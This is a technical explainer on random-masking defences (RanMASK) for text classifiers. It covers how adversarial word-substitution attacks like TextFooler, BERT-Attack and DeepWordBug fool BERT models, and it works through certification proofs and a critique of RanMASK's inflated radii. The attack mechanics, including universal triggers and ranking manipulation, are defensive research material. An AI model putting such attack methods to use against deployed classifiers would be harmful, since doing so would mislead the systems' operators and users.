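# Certified and empirical robustness in text defences built on random masking

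## Attacks on text classifiers and the two kinds of robustness claim

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sport and business for news items. Much of the research on attacking and defending classifiers uses BERT, a neural network that Google trained to predict words hidden from ordinary text, or RoBERTa, a close relative. These networks label ordinary text well, but a small deliberate change of wording can flip the label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example if a human reader would still give it the original label.

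In one family of defences, the defender makes many copies of an incoming text, blanks out a different random set of words in each, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the majority label. An attacker who has changed two or three words cannot tell which copies will still contain them. Some defenders call their classifier robust because they have proved, for a particular text, that no change to a few words could alter the majority label. Others use the word without such a proof, based on how well the classifier held up under known attacks.

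### What the attacker may change

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, list several sentences that fool a BERT sentiment classifier. It labels "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive, but replacing "intact" with "untouched" turns the label negative. Replacing the first "o" in "worthwhile" with a zero has the same effect on "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", though neither change would mislead a reader.

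A threat model defines which changes the attacker may make, and how many. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" differ at the second and fourth words, so their distance is 2. Both of the flips above have distance 1, since a misspelt word counts the same as a swapped one. The measure does not apply when the attacker inserts or deletes a word, because that changes the length of the text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes sentence-level attacks, which paraphrase whole sentences or add new ones, and Hamming distance does not suit these either.

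Zeng and colleagues require that an adversarial text differ from the original in at most *d* words and that the change be imperceptible. The second condition is harder to check because, strictly, only human annotators can judge whether the meaning has survived. Attack programs use an automatic similarity score instead.

Threat models differ considerably between papers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word in a text, but only with entries from a short list of similar words. Zeng and colleagues allow any replacement, but only for a few words. *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences by Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), caps the attacker at 30% of the words in AG News, a collection of short news items, and 10% in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. At the average lengths the paper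 gives, those caps are about 13 words in a news item and 20 in a review. On short texts, masking defences can typically prove robustness to changes in two to five words, so the attack tests and the proofs often concern attackers of quite different strength.

### How the standard attacks work

A threat model must also specify what the attacker can observe. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four cases. A gradient-based attack needs full knowledge of the network. A score-based attack needs only the classifier's numerical scores, such as 0.93 for "positive". A decision-based, or hard-label, attack uses only the predicted label, and a blind attack has no access to the classifier.

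The three attacks that recur in tests of masking defences are all score-based. Each finds the words the classifier depends on most, then alters them one at a time until the predicted label changes.

- **TextFooler**, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to fifty near-synonyms, discarding those that change the part of speech or shift the sentence's meaning too far. It keeps a substitute that flips the label or, failing that, the one that lowers the score most.
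- **BERT-Attack**, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ranks words by covering each with a mask token instead of deleting it. The substitutes come from BERT's own predictions for that position in that sentence, so no defender can list them in advance.
- **DeepWordBug**, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, also ranks words by their effect on the score, but then damages the spelling: it swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a character. "Heart" becomes "herat", which has no entry in the dictionary of a word-based classifier, and the classifier processes it as an unknown word.

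On IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. BERT-Attack cut it to 11.4% with fewer word changes and 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

All three depend on small changes in the scores. Deleting one word might lower a score from 0.98 to 0.91, which is enough to rank that word above its neighbours. When an attacker sees only the label, almost every deletion leaves it unchanged and so gives little basis for ranking the words, as *LimeAttack* (2023) points out. Decision-based attacks therefore need another kind of search. An early one, in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), keeps a population of candidate texts and looks for those that flip the label while staying as close as possible to the original in meaning. *LBA* (2026) compares a new label-only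 attack with four predecessors and includes TextFooler among the score-based baselines. TextFooler also remains a standard test for new defences, for instance in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025).

### "These attacks failed" and "no attack can succeed"

Suppose a defender runs TextFooler against 1,000 texts and 550 of them keep the correct label. That is a result about the altered texts that TextFooler happened to try. It is a claim of empirical robustness, meaning how well a classifier holds up against the particular attacks in the test. Certified robustness is a claim about every text the threat model permits. For a classifier *f*, a text *x* and a limit of *d* words, it reads:

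*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that differs from *x* in at most *d* words.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, make the same distinction between correct predictions on the examples that an attack algorithm generated and a theoretical guarantee for any example in the permitted set. A single counterexample refutes such a guarantee, but failed attacks cannot prove it, however many there are.

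Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of texts that are safe against everything in the threat model, because a real attack may miss flips that exist. The share with a proof is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on texts that are in fact safe. Jia and colleagues report both bounds for the same networks on IMDB. For a network they trained to make the proof succeed, the bounds were 75.0% and 74.2%, so the true share is known to within one percentage point. For one they trained on extra copies of the data with random synonym swaps, the bounds were 35.2% and 0.3%, and the true share could lie anywhere in between.

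A wide gap might only mean that the proof method is weak. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, ruled this out by choosing sentences short enough, and a set of typos small enough, to try every combination. One network trained on adversarial examples was 74.9% accurate against HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, but it classified only 25.8% of the sentences correctly under every combination of up to three typos. For example, the full search found that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" fooled the network, which HotFlip had missed. The gap depends heavily on how many changes the attacker can choose from. With synonyms, where there are far fewer alternatives, the figures were 76.8% and 74.6%.

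A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. For masking defences, it also holds only at a stated confidence, commonly 95%, because the defender estimates the vote from a random sample of masked copies. A certified label can still be wrong, so the usual measures count a certificate only when the label is also correct.

### Why nobody can simply try every change

Huang and colleagues could run the full search only on a small scale. In their movie-review data, the largest set for any sentence held 206 texts with one typo allowed, 21,116 with two, and 1,436,026 with three, where they had to stop. A full search is infeasible for longer texts. Jia and colleagues calculate that an IMDB review has a median of 10³¹ variants under their synonym lists.

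If an attacker can substitute any word, even two substitutions allow too many variants to check one by one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, assume a vocabulary of 50,265 entries, the size of RoBERTa's. A 38-word news item contains 703 pairs of positions, and each pair allows about 2.5 billion combinations of new words, which makes about 1.8 trillion altered texts. Classifying them at a thousand per second would take 56 years. Any guarantee against such substitutions therefore has to come from an argument that covers all the variants at once.

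### The measures

Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unattacked texts. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under a specified attack, and it means little unless the attack is named, because it can vary widely between attacks. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, an undefended RoBERTa classifier with a clean accuracy of about 94% on AG News had a robust accuracy of 15.8% under TextFooler and 33.0% under DeepWordBug. Many papers also report the attack success rate, the share of initially correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify.

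For certificates, the basic quantity is the certified radius of a text: the largest number of changed words for which the guarantee holds on that text. A radius of 0 means that the label is right but the proof does not cover even one change. To summarise a whole dataset, researchers use the median certified radius, or else the certified accuracy at *d* words, the share of texts with a correct label and a radius of at least *d*. Take five texts, with the radii that Zeng and colleagues use to explain the median:

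| Text | Majority label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | none |
| B | wrong | none |
| C | right | 1 |
| D | right | 2 |
| E | right | 3 |

Texts with a wrong label rank below any radius, so the median of the five is 1. Dropping A and B first would inflate it to 2. Certified accuracy is 60% at one word, 40% at two and 20% at three, and the median is the largest *d* at which it is at least 50%. The median does not depend on how large the radii above it are, so if text E's radius were 30, the median would still be 1.

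*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses "certified accuracy" for accuracy against an attacker who may replace every word, but only with listed synonyms. That percentage is not comparable to certified accuracy against an attacker who may change only a fixed number of words, such as two, but may replace them with anything.

### From adversarial training to randomised smoothing

Early defenders mostly relied on adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. This helps against the attack that supplied the examples but tends to help less against others. The first proofs of robustness for neural text classifiers came in 2019, when Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues separately applied interval bound propagation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number across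 the word's permitted substitutes. It then computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take, ending with a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no permitted substitution can change the prediction.

The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while their attack on the same reviews took over three hours. However, the bounds are loose because the ranges include many combinations of values that correspond to no actual words, and the excess accumulates from layer to layer. Training the network to keep its ranges narrow helps greatly, but it lowered the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' best IMDB model from 89% to 81%. Depth is a worse problem, because the bounds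 can loosen exponentially with the number of layers, as Zhao and colleagues note, and the standard BERT has twelve. Ye and colleagues add that these versions of the method need whole words as input, whereas BERT splits rarer words into pieces.

Randomised smoothing, which came from image classification, treats the model as a black box. The defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and derives the guarantee from how often it predicts each label. The derivation does not depend on the network's depth or architecture, so the method applies to BERT as readily as to a small network. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applied smoothing to images by discarding random pixels. Ye and colleagues brought smoothing to text by randomly replacing words with synonyms, and Zeng and colleagues introduced RanMASK,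 which hides random words much as Levine and Feizi hid pixels.

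## How a masked ensemble classifies a text

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) first described RanMASK in a preprint, and Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the same algorithm in a journal. Its base classifier is an ordinary model that labels one masked copy of the text at a time. The smoothed classifier is the whole system, which returns the label that the base classifier gives most often across these copies.

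### The procedure

The defender fine-tunes a pre-trained network such as RoBERTa, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. At each training step, RanMASK draws a small batch of texts, hides words at random in each, and adjusts the network to predict the right labels from the words that remain. The masking rate, the share of words hidden, is the same in training as in later use. Without this training, the network would have no practice at labelling a news item with nine in ten words hidden.

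To classify a new text of *h* words at masking rate *ρ*, the program then does the following:

1. It works out how many words to keep: *k* = *h* − *ρh*, rounded to the nearest whole number.
2. It picks *k* of the *h* positions at random, with every set of *k* positions equally likely, and replaces all the other words with the mask token.
3. The base classifier labels the resulting copy.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for many copies, counts the labels and returns the most frequent one.

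Every incoming text goes through the same steps, because the defender cannot know in advance which texts an attacker has altered.

An average AG News item has 43 words, and 90% masking leaves 4 of them visible. There are 123,410 ways to choose those 4, and about a trillion ways to choose half the words at 50% masking. The smoothed classifier is formally defined as returning the most probable label over all possible choices. In practice, the defender estimates that label from a random sample of masked copies. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies in their certification experiments.

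### Five copies of one sentence

The paper illustrates the procedure with "I really like the movie", which an attacker has changed to "I truly like this movie". The possible labels are positive, negative and neutral, and each masked copy keeps three of the five words. A black square stands for the mask token.

| Masked copy | Changed words still present | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I ■ like ■ movie | none | positive |
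| I truly ■ this ■ | both | negative |
| ■ truly like ■ movie | "truly" | positive |
| I ■ ■ this movie | "this" | neutral |
| ■ truly like this ■ | both | positive |

"Positive" gets three votes out of five, so the smoothed classifier returns the correct label. The labels are made up for illustration, but they follow a believable pattern in which the three copies that keep "like" are positive and the two that hide it are not. Only one of the three correct votes comes from a copy without any changed words. Such copies are rare because, of the ten ways to keep three words out of five, only one hides both changes, while six keep one of them and three keep both.

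### Counting labels or averaging scores

The example uses a vote ensemble, in which each copy contributes one label. A logit ensemble averages the raw scores (logits) that the base classifier gives each label across the copies, and returns the label with the highest average. The two ensembles can return different labels. Suppose the classifier scores "positive" 1 point above "negative" on two copies, and "negative" 5 points above "positive" on a third. The vote is two to one for "positive", but "negative" has the higher average score by 1 point.

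Voting and averaging logits give similar accuracy on clean text. With 90% masking on AG News, Zeng and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 89.1% to 91.2% for the vote and 88.5% to 89.8% for the averaged logits, over three test runs. RanMASK's guarantee applies only to the vote, because its proof is about label counts. The two ensembles also behave very differently under score-based attacks, since a small change of wording can shift the average without changing any vote.

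### Why mask-filling models suit the job

RanMASK uses the mask token from BERT and RoBERTa's pre-training. Zeng and colleagues chose these models because they can implicitly recover some information about a masked word, which keeps the base classifier's accuracy acceptable on heavily masked texts.

Image classifiers have no such token. When Levine and Feizi discarded random pixels, they needed a way to represent a missing one, since a value of zero already means black. They stored each grey pixel as a pair of numbers, its brightness *s* and 1 − *s*, and represented missing pixels as (0, 0), which no real shade produces.

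RanMASK may hide 90% of the words in a text, but BERT's pre-training hid only 15%, so the two do not match exactly. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that 15% is largely a convention. Their large models did best overall when pre-trained at 40%, and pre-training at 80% still preserved about 95% of performance on later tasks, although those models could barely reconstruct the hidden words. These results support RanMASK only indirectly, because the later tasks used complete texts. They suggest that a network can learn a good deal from heavily masked text, but it has to learn to classify such text during fine-tuning.

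*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination of mask-filling models and voting to search engines. A model compares masked copies of two documents, and the results are combined by vote to decide which document is more relevant to a query, so that an attacker cannot easily push a document into the top results by editing it.

### Copies that keep only some of the changes

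The RanMASK paper gives a different reason for expecting its method to work from the one behind the image method. Levine and Feizi's image method relies on copies that contain no altered pixels. Their images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and each copy keeps 45. If an attacker has altered 8 pixels, about 62% of the copies contain none of them and are identical to copies of the original image.

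Zeng and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough for text: few copies should contain *all* the changed words, because a copy with only some of them often still gets the right label. They mention preliminary experiments in which masking a few words of an adversarial text tended to restore the correct prediction. This is plausible because TextFooler and similar standard attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the flip may well depend on every change they have made.

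The masking rate affects how many copies still contain an attacker's changes. If an attacker changes two words in a 19-word sentence and the masking rate is 30%, each copy keeps 13 words. Only 9% of the copies hide both changes, while 46% keep one and another 46% keep both. The defence then depends heavily on the copies that keep one. For SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, Zeng and colleagues estimate that about half of the copies could contain every changed word at this rate, so they also tried using a language model to guide the choice of masks.

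At 90% masking, text is much closer to the image case. If an attacker changes five words of a 43-word news item, about 60% of the copies contain none of the changed words, and no copy can contain all five because each keeps only four words. The proof counts only copies without any changed words, so partly changed copies can help against real attacks but do not enlarge the certificate.

### The masking rate and its price

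The masking rate is the main setting the defender has to choose. A higher rate hides the attacker's changes in more of the copies, but it also leaves the base classifier less to go on. Zeng and colleagues report the following clean accuracies and median certified radii, with RoBERTa as the base classifier:

| Masking rate | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: median radius | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: median radius |
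|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 92.4% | 1 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | not reported | not reported |

Each figure comes from 1,000 texts, so differences of about a point mean little. On AG News, increasing masking from 40% to 90% raises the radius from 1 word to 5 and lowers clean accuracy by about five points. Increasing it to 95% lowers accuracy by another five points without increasing the radius. Accuracy drops much more for each added word of radius on SST-2, falling from 92.4% to 83.3% as the radius goes from 1 to 2. At 90% masking, training on SST-2 fails, with 49.6% accuracy on a two-label task, which is no better than chance.

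The image results show both sides of the trade-off. When Levine and Feizi kept only 5 pixels per copy, accuracy was 32% and there was no median certificate. The median certified radius peaked at 8 pixels when they kept 40 or 45, then fell to 4 when they kept 100, even though accuracy had risen to almost 99%. By then the ensemble already labelled nearly every image correctly, so keeping more pixels mainly made the attacker's changes more likely to appear in each copy.

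The published radii for RanMASK are probably one word too high. At 40% masking, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of the copies. If all of those copies switched to the same wrong label, the right label would lose, so the vote cannot guarantee robustness to even one changed word. The same is true at the other masking rates below 50%. The likely cause is an error in the published pseudocode, which increases the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed.

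Later results fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News for *CERT-ED* and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 words at 80%, 90% and 95% masking, each one word less than in the table. *MaskPure* (2024) presents a defence that masks words and fills them in again. It follows a similar certification procedure and reports a radius of 1 at a masking rate of only 10%, where a changed word would remain unmasked in nine copies out of ten. The trade-off follows the same pattern, but the best median radius is more likely 4 words than 5 on AG News, and more likely 1 than 2 on SST-2.

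Zeng and colleagues ran their attack tests at 90% masking on AG News but at 30% on SST-2, to preserve clean accuracy. A vote at 30% masking cannot certify robustness to any changes, so their SST-2 attack results are evidence of empirical robustness only.

### Why topics survive heavy masking and sentiment often does not

A news item about sport usually contains many words that point to sport. If 10 of its 43 words do so, a copy that keeps 4 words at random still contains at least one of them about two times in three. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, as in Zeng and colleagues' example of a text made up of neutral words and one positive word, "love". At any masking rate below 50%, most copies keep "love" and the majority label should be right. At 90%, nine copies in ten lose it, and the base classifier has to guess from the neutral words.

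For the same reason, text length affects robustness differently on news items and on SST-2. Longer news items tend to contain more topic words, and RanMASK's robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 30% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66% for items of more than 50 words. SST-2 showed no such trend, because longer sentences don't usually contain many more sentiment words.

Huang and colleagues tested RanMASK on a set of emails, to be sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and on IMDB film reviews. The texts in both sets average about 230 words, so length plays almost no part in the comparison. At 90% masking, clean accuracy was 97.7% on the emails, with a median radius of 6 words, and 86.9% on the reviews, with a median radius of 2. Huang and colleagues note that a review's sentiment can depend on whether one word, such as "not", is present.

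At 95% masking, accuracy was still 96.1% on the emails but fell to 50.0% on IMDB. Missing sentiment words are a doubtful explanation this time, because the same paper's own method, which deletes random words instead of masking them, was still 85.6% accurate on IMDB with 95% of the words deleted. Both methods leave about 12 words of an average review, so those words must carry enough information to identify the sentiment most of the time. Even with 99% deleted, which leaves about two words, accuracy was 68.0%.

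The difference is that a masked copy also contains about 220 mask tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that so many may confuse the base model on long texts. They also used the same training settings throughout, without tuning them for each method. IMDB's test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a classifier that gave every review the same label would score exactly 50.00%. A score of 50.00% therefore looks more like failed training than a limit on what 12 words can convey, and the failure on SST-2 at 90% masking may partly have the same cause.

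## Why a majority over random masks yields a guarantee

The proof behind RanMASK's certificates comes from Levine and Feizi, who called their image method randomised ablation. The proof works without any knowledge of how the base classifier works. It compares the votes on a text with the votes on an altered version, and puts an upper limit on the share of votes that a few changed words can affect. The argument is easiest to follow if we assume that the defender has classified every possible masked copy and so knows the vote shares exactly, without sampling error.

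### The proof

If a text has *h* words and each masked copy keeps *k* of them, there are C(*h*, *k*) possible copies, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Let *p* be the share of these copies to which the base classifier gives the top label. Suppose an attacker replaces *d* of the words with any words they choose. Four steps show how far *p* can then fall.

1. Pair each copy of the original text with the copy of the altered text that keeps the same positions. Both texts have *h* words, so every copy has exactly one partner.
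2. If a copy hides all the changed positions, it is identical to its partner. The base classifier gives both the same label, so the attack cannot affect that vote.
3. Count the remaining pairs. A copy that hides every changed word must take all *k* of its visible words from the *h* − *d* unchanged ones, and there are C(*h* − *d*, *k*) ways to do that. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*).
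4. At worst, every copy in that share voted for the top label before the attack and votes for something else afterwards. The top label's share then falls to *p* − Δ, and it cannot fall further.

If *p* − Δ is greater than 0.5, the top label keeps its majority whichever *d* positions the attacker changes and whatever they write there. An attacker who changes fewer words affects fewer copies, so the same test covers that case. The certified radius is the largest *d* that passes the test.

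The pairing requires the program to choose its masks independently of the words. If a language model guides the choice, a changed word can alter which positions the program hides, and a copy may no longer have an equally likely partner. The certificate therefore does not cover the variant of RanMASK with guided masks, which Zeng and colleagues used only in their attack tests.

Levine and Feizi's bound also limits how much an attack can raise a label's share, again to at most Δ. This matters because the defender sees only the text that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If that text has a radius of 4, every text within four word changes of it gets the same label, including the original if the attacker changed no more than four words.

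### A certificate for a 40-word text

Suppose a news item has 40 words and the masking rate is 90%, so each copy shows 4 words. There are 91,390 possible copies. If the attacker changes 4 words, 58,905 of these copies (64.5%) show none of the changed words, and the remaining share, Δ, is 0.355. The table gives Δ for other numbers of changes, and the share of votes the top label needs before the attack.

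| Changed words | Copies that show none of them | Δ | Share *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,251 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 73,815 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 66,045 | 0.277 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 58,905 | 0.355 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 52,360 | 0.427 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 46,376 | 0.493 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 40,920 | 0.552 | impossible |

If 90% of the copies vote for the right label, the certified radius is 4. After four changes the label still has at least 54.5% of the votes, but after five it might have only 47.3%.

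Even a unanimous vote cannot certify seven changes here, because more than half the copies would show a changed word. For long texts, the share of copies that hide all *d* changed words is roughly the masking rate raised to the power *d*, and certifying *d* changes requires this share to exceed one half. The masking rate must therefore be above 50% to certify one change, about 71% for two and about 87% for five.

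A higher masking rate makes Δ smaller, but usually makes *p* smaller as well. If each copy showed only 2 of the 40 words, Δ for five changes would drop from 0.427 to 0.237, and a 74% share of the votes would be enough to certify against five changes, but the base classifier would have to reach that share while seeing only two words at a time. The same trade-off explains why Levine and Feizi's median radius peaked. Certifying against eight changed pixels takes about 88% of the votes with 45 pixels visible and is impossible with 100 visible.

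The threshold of 0.5 allows for all the other votes going to a single rival label. When there are more than two labels, the defender can sometimes certify more by looking at the runner-up's share, *q*. An attack can take at most Δ from the top label and give at most Δ to the runner-up, so the label is safe if *p* − *q* is greater than 2Δ. Suppose the 40-word item has four possible labels, with vote shares of 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%. After five changes, the top label still has at least 47.3% and no rival can have more than 46.7%, so the radius is 5 instead of 4. However, Levine and Feizi note that the defender must then estimate several shares at once, and the estimation error can grow with the number of labels.

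### Why blanks work better than random replacements

A defender could also randomise a text or image by replacing parts of it with random values. At about the same time as Levine and Feizi's work, Lee and colleagues proposed a method for images that keeps each pixel with a fixed probability and otherwise gives it a random value. The classifier therefore cannot tell which pixels are genuine, as it could if the replaced pixels were blank.

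Levine and Feizi compared blanking pixels with replacing them by random values on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, using settings for which both methods need 59.6% of the votes to certify one change. Both methods keep about a tenth of the pixel values. Under the simplifying assumption that all images are equally likely, a copy with blanks carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, while a copy with random values carries about 51,000. With this extra information, the base classifier can reach a higher *p* for the same Δ. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the median certified radius was 16 pixels with blanks and 1 with random values. On handwritten digits, it was 8 with blanks and 4 with random values.

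### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Step 4 of the proof assumes that one changed word can make the classifier mislabel any masked copy in which it is visible. Real attacks are often weaker. Levine and Feizi ran an existing attack on their digit classifier, which used 10,000 masked copies for each prediction. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, while the median certificate covered 8. The gap could be due to the proof's worst-case assumption or, equally, to a weak attack.

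Zeng and colleagues rely on partly changed copies, but these offer less protection against universal triggers, words or short phrases that steer a classifier when added to almost any input. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that any trigger word left visible can be enough for such an attack to succeed. In its tests with language models that classify text from a written prompt, the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time at a low masking rate. Raising the masking rate from 30% to 80% lowered the success rate by only about 6 points, while accuracy fell by about 35. These triggers are inserted words, which Hamming distance does not cover, but an attacker could write similar words over existing ones, so the proof's assumption about partly masked attacks is plausible.

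Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that, for the top label, the runner-up condition is the best that can be proved from the vote shares alone, apart from a small refinement for rounding. If an attacker makes even one more change than this condition allows, some base classifier with the same vote shares would lose the label or end in a tie. Any method that certifies more words at the same masking rate must therefore use further information about the base classifier.

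### RanMASK's smaller deduction

RanMASK tries to use such information. An attacker gains nothing by changing a copy that was already wrong, so the top label can lose only those copies that both show a changed word and were right before the attack. Zeng and colleagues define β as the probability that the base classifier labels a copy of the original text correctly, given that the copy shows at least one of the positions the attacker changes. The loss is then at most βΔ instead of Δ, and the condition becomes:

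*p* − βΔ > 0.5.

The left-hand side is the share of masked copies that are classified correctly and show none of the changed words, so the attacker cannot alter their votes. For one given pair of texts, the theorem is correct and at least as good as the original condition. Zeng and colleagues say in their 2021 preprint that Levine and Feizi's version is the case where β is 1.

However, β depends on which positions the attacker changes, and the defender does not know these positions. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by choosing sets of positions at random, generating masked copies, keeping those that show at least one chosen position, and measuring how often the base classifier is right on them. Averaged over the sets, the result was almost the same as *p*, the share of right votes over all copies, so their certification algorithm uses the observed share of right votes as β.

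With β equal to *p*, the condition becomes *p*(1 − Δ) > 0.5. In the 40-word example, 0.90 × 0.573 is 0.516, so the radius is 5 instead of 4. Certifying five changes requires 87.3% of the votes, compared with 92.7% under the original condition.

As evidence for the substitution, Zeng and colleagues report the Jensen-Shannon divergence between β and *p*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. They used 200 random sets of positions and 10,000 masks for each set, with masking rates from 10% to 90%. The divergences were below 0.000025 on AG News and 0.0000175 on SST-2 once enough words were changed.

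### Why an average cannot replace the worst case

We should expect these tiny differences from any classifier, however easy it is to attack. If *d* positions are chosen at random, each masked copy has the same probability Δ of showing at least one of them, whether its vote is right or wrong. On average, then, the copies that show a chosen position have the same share of right votes as all the copies together. The average β is therefore exactly *p*, and the measured differences come only from sampling. The experiment gives no information about the positions an attacker would pick.

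An attacker can pick the words that matter most. The classifier is most likely to label a copy correctly when it shows those words, so β for those positions is higher than average and can reach 1. Suppose a classifier has to label the six-word sentence "The whole film was a delight" as positive or negative, and each copy shows two words. There are 15 possible copies, and 5 of them show "delight". The classifier labels all 5 correctly, along with 7 of the 10 that hide the word. If the attacker then changes "delight" to "disaster", the classifier labels every copy that shows the new word as negative.

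| Copies | Number | Positive before the attack | Positive after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the last word | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hide the last word | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 15 | 12 | 7 |

Before the attack *p* is 0.8, and Δ for one change is one third. RanMASK's condition gives 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533, which is above one half, so it certifies the sentence against any single change. But the attack makes only one change and flips the vote by 8 to 7. The original condition gives 0.8 − 0.333 = 0.467, so it correctly does not certify the sentence. The attack does change what the sentence means, but the certificate is supposed to cover any replacement, and a classifier could react the same way to a harmless one. The average of β over the six positions is exactly 0.8, but β is 1 for the position the attacker chose.

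The 40-word example can fail in the same way. Suppose five words identify the topic so clearly that the base classifier is right whenever it sees at least one of them, and that it is right on 82.5% of the copies that show none. Overall it is right on 90% of the copies, so RanMASK's condition certifies five changes. If the attacker replaces those five words with words that point just as clearly to another topic, the right label keeps only 47.3% of the votes. The right label then loses if the classifier had already assigned most of the misclassified copies to that same false topic. This classifier is not unusual, and TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug all begin by looking for the most influential words.

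The certificate can fail even when β is below 1. With *p* at 0.90 and five changes, β can lie anywhere between about 0.77 and 1, depending on the positions, and the five-word certificate fails if β is above 0.937 for any set of five. The average β, 0.90, is close to that limit. β is a probability and can equal 1, although the journal article describes it as "far less than 1 by its definition". In this example, the article's own estimate of β is above 0.87 whenever its condition certifies five changes.

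Replacing β with *p* therefore turns a worst-case bound into an estimate of what would happen on average if an attacker chose the positions at random and then wrote the most damaging words possible in them. This objection follows from RanMASK's own theorem, which remains valid, and does not come from a published critique. A defender could still safely use a β below 1 if it were at least as high as the largest value for any set of positions, but there are 658,008 ways to choose five positions out of 40. Without such a bound, the safe choice is 1, which gives Levine and Feizi's condition again.

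### What this means for the published radii

In the 40-word example, the two conditions rarely differ by more than one word. RanMASK's published median radii on AG News also differ by one word from those in the rerun by Huang and colleagues. At 90% masking, for example, the published median is 5 words and the rerun's is 4. β could explain this gap, but neither paper shows that it does.

The experiments also differed in their test sets and sampling. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 test texts and 5,000 masked copies for each certificate, while Huang and colleagues used the full test set of 7,600 texts and 4,000 copies. They report average lengths of 43 and 37.8 words, respectively. Huang and colleagues describe their sampling and confidence level, but do not say which condition they applied to RanMASK. The error in the published pseudocode would also add a word to every radius under either condition.

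The results at 80% masking, where the published median was 3 and the later one was 2, suggest that the difference comes from the pseudocode rather than β. At that rate, a 43-word news item has 9 visible words, and Δ for three changes is 0.515. Since *p* cannot be greater than 1, *p*(1 − Δ) is at most 0.485, so RanMASK's own condition cannot certify three changes on such a text. Rounding makes certification possible at some other lengths, but only if around 95% or more of the copies are classified correctly. A median of 3 is therefore very unlikely under either condition. At 90% masking, both conditions can in principle certify five changes, so the results there cannot distinguish between the two causes.

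### The same estimate in later work

Later certificates build on the RanMASK theorem. Lou and colleagues rely on it for their prompt-based classifiers. Liu and colleagues adapt it to search ranking in RobustMask, where they certify that documents outside the top results stay outside them. They also replace β with an average over random positions, and report divergences below 0.00001 on 100 examples to support this.

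Estimating β from the unaltered text is harder to defend for ranking. In RanMASK, β describes masked copies of the original text, which the defender can examine. In RobustMask, β is the average relevance score of masked copies that leave the attacker's new words visible. The attacker chooses those words to raise the score, and the scores of the unaltered document do not limit how high it can rise. Using that document to estimate β therefore assumes that the attack has little effect, which is what the certificate is meant to prove.

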